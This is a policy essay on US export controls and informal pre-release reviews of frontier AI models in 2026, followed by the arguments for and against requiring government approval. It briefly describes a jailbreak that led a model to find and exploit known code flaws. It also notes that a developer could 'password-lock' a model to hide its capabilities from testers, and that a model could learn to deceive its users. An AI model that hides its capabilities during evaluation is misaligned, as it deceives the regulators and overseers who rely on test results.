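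The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving American citizens. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, and an export rule had the effect of a domestic recall. A developer that already verified its customers' nationality could have complied and kept much of its American business.

### What each side said about the reasons

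The administration gave more than one reason for the export controls. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, cited the jailbreak. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, he said officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about it, and that Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

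On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over findings like that, no frontier developer could release anything. A source close to the company also denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

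Later tests supported Anthropic's position on the jailbreak. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

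Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert to whom Anthropic showed the report. The officials' best answer to the comparison with weaker models came from one who told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards could expose abilities that no other public model had. That is a reasonable worry about such a model in general, but Anthropic found that this technique reached none of those abilities. Even if the jailbreak was trivial, the administration could still have been right to worry about Chinese access to Mythos, a separate concern that predated Amazon's report.

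Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said it was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. An ordinary export license application goes to State, Defense and Energy, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval.

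The two sides could disagree so completely partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. With a common scale, officials could still have acted, but they would have had to explain which scores they disputed.

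### How Anthropic got its models back

Commerce restored access in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but did not mention Fable. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, and on July 1 Anthropic put Fable back on sale around the world, 19 days after the shutdown.

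Lutnick attached conditions in a letter described by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms gave the government some say over Anthropic's future models.

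The product changed less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, and it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and Fable's users then get an answer from an older model. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see what the 19 days achieved for security apart from the commitments.

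### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

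OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the general public. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI used softer wording in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It called the preview a short-term step and said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

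In OpenAI's tests, the model had not reached the most dangerous category of the company's safety policy. The strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

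CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". The general release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman said that day that he had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

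A White House official denied that anyone had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the disclaimer in the June 2 order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

It is hard to tell how voluntary OpenAI's decision was. Its talks with the government began before the action against Anthropic, and there is no report that officials threatened it. But it agreed to a kind of launch it openly disliked two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's product in a day, and it could have taken that into account without being threatened. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

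### A framework that nobody outside can read

The order had called for a more orderly process under a voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework and planned to discuss it with industry partners the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It did not release the document. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials also withheld the testing metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

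The order made the benchmark classified, plausibly because publishing the hacking tasks that worry the NSA could help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. The government could still explain how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can become a trusted partner without revealing the tests.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the administration to publish the framework. The large developers had read it, but the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that plans to publish a model's weights has the greatest need to know the rules beforehand, because it cannot withdraw the weights if officials object after release.

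The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

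### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Amazon, whose report had set off the June crisis, did not sign. The Accord contains four commitments without dates, is nonbinding and carries no penalties.

A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees it. The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the six companies on December 3 to agree on dates. Under the schedule reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until December 31 to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical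 safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments concern how a company runs itself and give the government no say over the release of a particular model. They also set no date by which auditors must finish their work, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a model on January 2 and be in full compliance. The deadlines that they do set were the newest part of the federal arrangements as of December 6, and they were voluntary.

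The testing body, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The story, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said the arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence. Those concerns matter more if the center's tests determine when a company can release a product than if they only inform the company.

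### How well the word "licensing" fits

Critics were calling the system "de facto licensing" within a day of the June 12 letter. The phrase is partly misleading, because the system has only some features of a license.

| Feature of a license | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who decides | The Commerce Secretary | Unclear: two White House offices made the request, and CAISI ran tests |
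| Power to stop a release | Yes, with criminal and civil penalties | No formal order; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Conditions | Security work, reporting, and cooperation on future models | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Power to withdraw permission | Yes, Commerce could reimpose the controls | None announced |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None |
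| Written reasons | A general risk, without evidence | None published |
| Appeal | No set route back; the two sides negotiated | No set route; the two sides negotiated |

For 18 days, Anthropic was under something close to a literal licensing requirement. Lutnick's letter required the company to apply for a license before any foreign national could use the models. The letter did not cover release to Americans, but the shutdown cut off their access too. The official who told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos "would need to go through the administration" was describing a general rule, but no published document contained it.

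The label fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI could have refused the request, and a company that needs a license has no such choice. If it had refused, officials would have had to find and use a legal power, and their best candidate was the export rule whose legal basis was already in doubt. Still, a government that can usually get its way by asking controls releases in practice. The reviews continued after the June emergency, and by September OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was going through one.

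The administration's defenders can argue that officials handled a new danger quickly with the tools they had. Both episodes ended within three weeks, while the Romney bill would have allowed 90 days for a single review. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, told Semafor that the department had worked "in just two weeks" to protect security and American leadership in AI. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

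Some of that speed came from leaving out the features in the lower half of the table. A department can act in an afternoon if it does not have to consult other agencies, set out its evidence or give the company time to respond. Four House members, two from each party, asked about these omissions in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, who would decide, and by when. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. A license applicant would normally know the answers to the first three questions before applying.

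Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike. Officials gave Anthropic an order but made a request of OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI had been more cooperative, as the administration's account suggests. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that resolving the dispute might take only an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The White House denied any connection with its earlier fight with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts. Under a licensing law, officials could not lawfully refuse a company a license because of its attitude, and a court could review their written decision.

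Adam Conner makes the fullest case for the label in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, and that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public does. He worries most that this power could be misused. Since outsiders don't know how officials pick trusted partners, he writes, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. This example is hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider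 giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

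## The case for requiring approval

The best-known endorsements of approval are a few years old. In 2024 *Certified Safe* listed Sam Altman, Jason Matheny and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as supporters, based on statements from 2023, and Altman has since grown warier of regulation. More recently, Sexton's 2026 memo for Third Way proposed keeping models that fail a review off the market. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, used economic theory to reach a similar policy, in which trials are compulsory and the government then decides on release.

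Supporters rely on five arguments. Some of them justify a veto over releases, while others show only that the present rules are too weak.

### Some releases cannot be undone

If a model cannot be recalled once other people have copies, copies tend to get out, and some of the model's dangers are discovered only later, then a regulator who waits for proof of harm will be too late to stop it. To be useful, a refusal has to come before release.

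Copies of AI models spread through publication, theft and imitation, and Anderljung and colleagues collected early examples. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, hoping to recreate ChatGPT. Later research found that models trained this way do not match the larger model's abilities. Rivals can also build an equivalent from scratch. A group of researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. In 2026 OpenAI matched the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview within about a month of Anthropic's announcement.

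Theft is harder to document, but a model's weights are usually a single computer file that a thief could copy. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research finding that even large investments in security might not keep out the most capable states. Running a stolen model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

Opponents can point to June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. For models that stay on a company's own servers, a power to order withdrawals might achieve most of what a power to approve would.

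Supporters reply that withdrawing a model ends future use but does not recover what people have already taken from it. An attacker who used it to write a working exploit, for example, still has the exploit. This is true, but the damage is more limited than if the attacker had the model itself, so the irreversibility argument is strongest for open-weight models. Requiring approval at release also does not prevent theft of the model, which can happen before release.

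Guerreiro and colleagues recommend different rules depending on whether officials can reverse a release. If they can, they should often start with a limited trial, since its results can inform the later decision. If they cannot, they should allow the release only when its expected benefits at least equal its expected harms. Anderljung and colleagues regard open publication as generally a public good, but would hold back dangerous models until someone knows how to release them safely. They compare this to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the vendor has had time to fix it.

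### Most of the harm would fall on outsiders

A developer collects the income from its model, but if someone used the model to attack a power grid or engineer a disease, most of the people hurt would never have used it. If companies weigh only the losses they would bear, they will release some models that do more expected harm than good.

Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion from users who value it at exactly that much. It would also cause $40 billion of expected harm, of which only $2 billion would fall on the developer. Releasing the model would leave the developer $8 billion better off and society as a whole $30 billion worse off.

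Economists' usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm its model causes, but this can fail when the developer is more optimistic than the public about the danger. If the two agree, a developer that had to pay for the other $38 billion of harm would hold the model back, and no official would need to judge it. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the remedy works in this case in their economic model, but they assume that developers are more optimistic than everyone else. A developer that puts the expected harm at $4 billion, a tenth of the public's figure, expects to pay $4 billion and still releases the model.

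Officials could instead charge a tax in advance, based on their own estimate of the harm. This tax can get the final decision right, but only by taking all the revenue from a harmful product, which amounts to a ban. It generally does not lead to an early trial of the right size, because the tax that would do so depends on what each developer privately believes, and developers would overstate their worry to pay less.

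Direct control avoids the problem because officials do not need to know what developers believe. They let a company release a product at once unless the public's uncertainty about it is high. In that case, they first limit the number of users and study the results, then either approve a full release or order the company to withdraw the product. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this policy gives the best possible outcome in their model. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a voluntary version of this limited stage.

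The proof measures welfare by society's estimate of the danger, so it can't show that the estimate is correct. If the developers' optimism is justified, the veto blocks useful products. The result also depends on the assumption that the regulator makes no mistakes and has no political motives.

An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023) reached a different conclusion. It found that neither approval nor liability was enough by itself. When testing was cheap, compulsory trials combined with liability gave the best outcome, without a veto. Both versions favor compulsory trials, so together they support mandatory testing more firmly than they support approval.

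### Developers know more than the public and compete on speed

Customers and officials cannot see most of what a developer knows about its own model. A developer that spends an extra month on tests also loses business if a competitor releases a model in the meantime. Supporters conclude that someone outside the company should examine the model, and that every company should have to wait for that review before releasing one.

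The second half of that conclusion applies even to companies that want to be careful. Two developers might each prefer to test for another four weeks if the other did the same, but if neither can trust the other to wait, both will release now. A rule that binds both would give each the outcome it preferred. As an example of this pressure, *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pushed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

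The best counterexample is Mythos, which Anthropic chose not to sell to the general public although no law required this. Its decision suggests that competition does not always stop companies from being cautious. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about its risks. But Anthropic's restraint did not bind OpenAI, and the month or so before OpenAI caught up is a fair measure of how much time one company can gain by acting alone.

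Another objection is that disclosure could close the gap in knowledge without giving anyone a veto. *Certified Safe* responds that disclosure and registration lack effective enforcement. Under an approval rule, a company that withholds information cannot sell its product, so it has a reason to disclose it.

The regulator must still understand the applications it receives. According to figures in *Certified Safe*, only about 5 percent of people with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with about 9 percent of all people with doctorates. An approval rule helps by putting the burden of proof on the company, and a regulator that reviews only a few models a year needs fewer experts. But officials who cannot understand an application will tend either to trust the company or to refuse approval out of caution.

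### Liability cannot repair a catastrophe

Victims who sue have to prove their case, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. The threat of lawsuits therefore does too little to make companies guard against very large disasters.

A company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than $50 billion, whether it causes $50 billion or $500 billion of damage. If the larger disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected bill is at most $500 million. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same problem when they cap a developer's payments at its sales revenue. Under that cap, charging for harm afterward fails even if everyone agrees about the risks, while their system of trials and approval still works.

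Victims would also often have to prove that the developer was negligent, which is hard when even experts understand the models poorly. *Certified Safe* adds that courts are unlikely to blame a company for using the safety measures that are standard in its industry. A developer therefore has little legal reason to invent better ones.

Compulsory insurance is the most promising way to make liability work. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the developer, demand precautions and charge more for risky models. The government would not have to judge any model, and victims could collect from a larger pool of money.

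However, insurers care only about losses they can be made to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on frontier AI, argues that the scope of liability limits how much insurers can regulate. If a victim cannot prove negligence, the insurer has no reason to prevent the injury. Insurers are also reluctant to cover AI. Guerreiro and colleagues mention recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

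The argument is a good reason not to rely on liability alone, but it does not establish that approval is the right addition. A law could instead require tests, better security or larger financial reserves. *Certified Safe* proposes keeping liability alongside approval, partly to encourage companies to comply.

### A veto makes companies produce evidence

A company free to release its product will stop testing when further tests no longer seem worth the cost. A regulator with higher standards and the power to refuse approval can make the company keep testing. Requiring approval may therefore produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for, even if the regulator rarely refuses.

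Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the Food and Drug Administration, developed this idea long before the debate over AI. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a company and a regulator who are both unsure how good a new product is. The company can submit the product, withdraw it, or pay for another experiment with a public result. It profits from any product that reaches the market, while the regulator accepts only those above a certain quality.

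Suppose a regulator can veto any product whose estimated quality is below 0.41, and the existing evidence for a company's product is worth ten trials, four of them successful, for an estimate of 0.40. Without the regulator, the company would sell the product now, because another trial would cost money and could not increase its expected income. The veto means it has to run another trial first. If the trial succeeds, the estimate rises to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the product passes. If it fails, the estimate falls to 4/11, or about 0.36, and the company must either withdraw the product or pay for a second trial. Success in the second trial would raise the estimate to 5/12, or about 0.42, just enough to pass.

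The two sides disagree only about how good the product has to be, but this leads to experiments that the company would have skipped. In the second half of the model, the results make buyers less uncertain about approved products, so they are more willing to try them and faster to switch to better ones. Approval could therefore increase the use of a product even if it did little for safety. A hospital that hesitates to adopt an AI model might be more willing to buy one if a regulator had checked its test results.

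Carpenter and colleagues warn that their model is not a general argument for creating an "FDA" in other fields, since it leaves out some of the costs. They also assume that experiments are unbiased and their results are visible, so the company cannot hide a failure.

*Certified Safe* applies the idea to AI, drawing on *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Carpenter and Carson Ezell. In a passage it quotes, they expect the regulator to set a higher bar for launching a product than the company would, which gives the company reasons to test more and to follow the regulator's preferred practices more closely. They also point out that drug companies make most of their money from new products, so they have good reason to behave well towards a regulator whose approval they will need again. AI developers are in a similar position, because a newer model overtakes each of their products within about a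 year. Aircraft makers depend less on constant approval of new designs, which *Certified Safe* suggests may help explain why Boeing was willing to mislead regulators about the 737 MAX.

Approval fits AI badly in other respects, several of which *Certified Safe* takes from Carpenter and Ezell:

- **Small samples and undefined risks.** A drug regulator can draw on trials with thousands of patients and on a century of recorded side effects. An AI regulator would see a few models a year and worry mainly about disasters that have never happened.
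- **Incomplete requirements.** Regulators may assume that future harms will resemble the worst ones they have already seen, and leave the others off their list.
- **Dishonest results.** Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have shown that a developer could similarly "password-lock" a model so that it appears less capable until someone enters the password.
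- **Too many applicants.** Carpenter and Ezell worry that a regulator could have more companies to supervise than it can manage. *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem at the frontier, where training is extremely expensive. But it also cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. A regulator that never changed its threshold could therefore have a great many applicants.

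Supporters can reply that some of these problems are reasons to start requiring approval. Companies will invest more in good tests if their sales depend on them, and a regulator can repeat some experiments, keep others secret and protect employees who report fraud. A Volkswagen employee told regulators about the company's emissions-cheating devices against his supervisors' instructions. But a regulator's veto also gives companies a stronger motive to cheat, because a bad result blocks the product's release. The veto also cannot fix an uninformative test, so its value depends on how accurate the tests are.

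Even honest and accurate tests can cost too much. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compared ways of dividing power between the party that does the research and the party that evaluates it, with drug approval as the main application. When research is costly enough, society does better to leave the decision to the party doing the research. A company that has to pay for a long series of tests, with no assurance of approval, may give up on a useful product.

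Testing is less of a burden for AI developers than for drug companies. *Certified Safe* notes that once someone has built a test for AI models, running it usually takes far less time than a clinical trial or even a flight test. Waiting is a larger burden than testing, because the paper estimates that no lead in the AI industry lasts longer than a year.

### When a review is worth the delay

All five arguments hold only if the harm a review prevents is greater than the loss from the delay it causes. To state this as a simple rule, let *p* be the chance that a model causes serious harm if nobody reviews it, *d* the chance that a review would prevent that harm, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the loss from the delay.

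Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With one, it is (1 − *d*) × *p* × *H*, plus the cost *C*. The review is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay costs $2 billion in lost benefits, a disaster would cost $500 billion, and a review has an even chance of preventing it. The review pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 500), or 0.8 percent. People who agree on everything else can still reach opposite conclusions about the review if they disagree about that chance. Someone who puts it at 5 percent will expect the review to save $12.5 billion, more than six times its cost, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will expect savings of $250 million, an eighth of its cost.

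The result is just as sensitive to how well the review works:

| Chance that a review prevents the harm (*d*) | Chance of harm above which the review is worthwhile (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.44% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4% |

*d* is high only if testers find the danger, officials act on it, and the people who would have misused the model do not get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. If the chances of these are 80, 90 and 70 percent, *d* is about 50 percent. If a foreign developer is about to publish a similar model, the third chance might be only 10 percent. Then *d* falls to about 7 percent, and the review is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 5.6 percent.

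Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how the model is released. If a company can switch off a hosted model after the first attacks, limiting the damage to $100 billion, a review is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds 4 percent. With open weights, the full $500 billion is at stake, so a 0.8 percent chance is enough. The rule therefore gives open-weight models priority for review over equally dangerous hosted ones.

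Nobody can supply reliable values for *p* and *d*. Guerreiro and colleagues note that even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about threats to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. *Certified Safe* contrasts AI with commercial space launches, for which the Federal Aviation Administration can set a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties from hazards such as falling debris. The report mentions the alternative of requiring developers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, provided the remaining risk is not clearly unacceptable. This avoids the need for a precise estimate, but officials must then decide what is reasonable.

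Some supporters treat uncertainty itself as a reason for caution. This holds in the Guerreiro model because harm there grows with the square of an AI model's unintended effects, so greater uncertainty means greater expected harm. Under the simpler rule, uncertainty about *p* does not raise expected harm, because the true chance could as easily be lower than the estimate as higher.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for the riskiest AI activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of the time might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. Mythos's hacking ability is evidence that *p* has since risen for cyberattacks. It is weaker evidence about *d*, because Anthropic itself found the danger and restricted the model without a regulator.

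## The case against requiring approval

Most opponents of approval accept that some models are dangerous. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, and Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, both call the worries about Mythos legitimate. They argue, however, that a government veto would catch few of the dangers and do damage of its own. Both wrote in May 2026, when the White House was considering an approval process like the FDA's.

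Opponents of required approval propose different alternatives. Castro, at the Center for Data Innovation, wants more money for CAISI's testing. Lyons, at the American Enterprise Institute, would rely on lawsuits and on companies policing themselves. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, prefers voluntary tests, and a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute wants a law limited to significant risks.

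Some of the loudest opponents also have money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) describes itself in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) as a leading investor in AI startups and open-source developers. Rules that burden those companies would lower the value of its investments.

### Judging a general-purpose tool in advance

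A drug regulator assesses whether a substance is safe for a particular condition. Lyons argues that this works because a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks can be measured. A language model responds to a nearly unlimited range of requests, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone estimate the odds. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, similarly argued in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out* that laboratory tests can cover only a little of what people will do with such a tool. Both he and Lyons expect government certification to create a false sense of security.

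It is also unclear what officials would be approving. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons a simple approval rule would suit frontier AI poorly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers now combine several models with other software, and that many models perform better when given more computing time. If testers give a model one minute per task, the results are weak evidence of what it can do in ten hours.

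Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who proposed in June 2026 that the government be able to block dangerous models, concedes much of this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) grants that regulators often lack the information they need. He says this was a good reason to ask only for transparency in earlier years, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but he thinks Mythos changed that. His proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials would therefore not have to predict how a hospital or a law firm might use the model.

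This answers part of the objection, but only if the rule covers a short list of dangers. Lyons's main example is hallucination, models' tendency to state false things confidently, but a model that invents court cases can still be tested for its ability to break into a network. If the rule required officials to certify that a model was "safe" in general, Lyons would be right that they couldn't. The problem of computing time remains even for a short list.

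Lyons's alternative also suffers from the uncertainty he describes. He argues that developers cannot predict their models' failures, but he relies on their "superior knowledge of their own models" to keep the public safe. Companies can correct a mistake faster than an agency can, but they too have to decide whether to release a model without knowing everything it can do.

### Regulating harm where it happens

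If officials cannot foresee how people will use a model, the government could wait and punish those who misuse it. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, a16z calls regulating development "a bank shot", an indirect way to reach a goal that the law could pursue directly. To prevent fraud, for instance, a government can prosecute fraudsters or require an assessment from everyone who builds a tool that might help them. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, also from a16z, proposes applying existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection law to people who use AI, and giving enforcement agencies the staff to bring cases.

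This argument is persuasive for fraud or discrimination in hiring, where there is an identifiable victim, the offender usually has something to lose, and the laws already exist. It is much weaker for disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers arise during training. If a model has learned to deceive its users, they can neither detect nor fix the problem, and they may be its first victims.

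Rules on use can also be a heavy burden if they apply before any harm occurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions such as hiring. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. But this is an argument against requiring users to complete paperwork before any harm occurs, which a16z does not propose.

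Alongside punishment, a16z's roadmap suggests that a federal office test models for abilities that bear on national security, such as helping with chemical or biological attacks or evading human control. The firm and the supporters of approval therefore both see a use for government tests for the worst risks, but they disagree about whether a bad result should stop a release.

### What a review costs a small developer

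Much of the cost of a review is the same whatever the size of the company. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* points out that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a review, but a startup cannot.

Suppose, with invented figures, that outside testing, security audits and paperwork cost $10 million per model. The table compares three developers, first if every developer needs a review, and then if the law exempts any company that spends less than $1 billion a year on AI research.

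| Developer | Yearly research spending | Spending on this model | Review as a share of that, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $100 million | $40 million | 25% | 0% |
| Medium | $1.1 billion | $400 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Large | $10 billion | $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Without an exemption, the small developer pays a share fifty times as large as the large developer's, and it must also pay its staff while it waits for a decision. Some investors would not fund it. An exemption removes these costs.

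The $1 billion line comes from sample wording by Ball and Ramakrishnan, who count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published alongside Amodei's essay, proposes a similar threshold. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Even a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) treats compliance costs as a reason to exempt smaller companies. The entry-cost argument therefore applies mainly to a broad rule.

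An exemption also has drawbacks. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* warns that a fast-growing startup could suddenly face the same duties as the largest companies in the world. The medium company in the example pays 2.5 percent, five times the large company's share, but that is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

A small developer with a dangerous model poses a greater difficulty. As training gets cheaper, a company that spends $40 million may be able to build a model that once would have cost $2 billion. Lawmakers would then have to leave its model unreviewed or bring back the 25 percent charge. The government could pay for the review instead, but ten such reviews would use up the $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI.

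### Who benefits from the rule

Large companies have a reason to ask for a review if it keeps out small competitors. Lyons writes that economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman called for licensing in 2023. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who observed that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an early essay, argued that restricting advanced models to licensed companies would benefit only the incumbents.

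Anthropic is now the main target of this suspicion. When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic does have an interest in such rules, since it sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give their models away.

The other large developers have not consistently sought rules that would protect them from competitors. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that heavy-handed prior approval would be disastrous, and a year later OpenAI objected to the government's control over the launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's proposal would apply to Anthropic and exempt most startups, so it would burden a challenger only once the challenger had become large.

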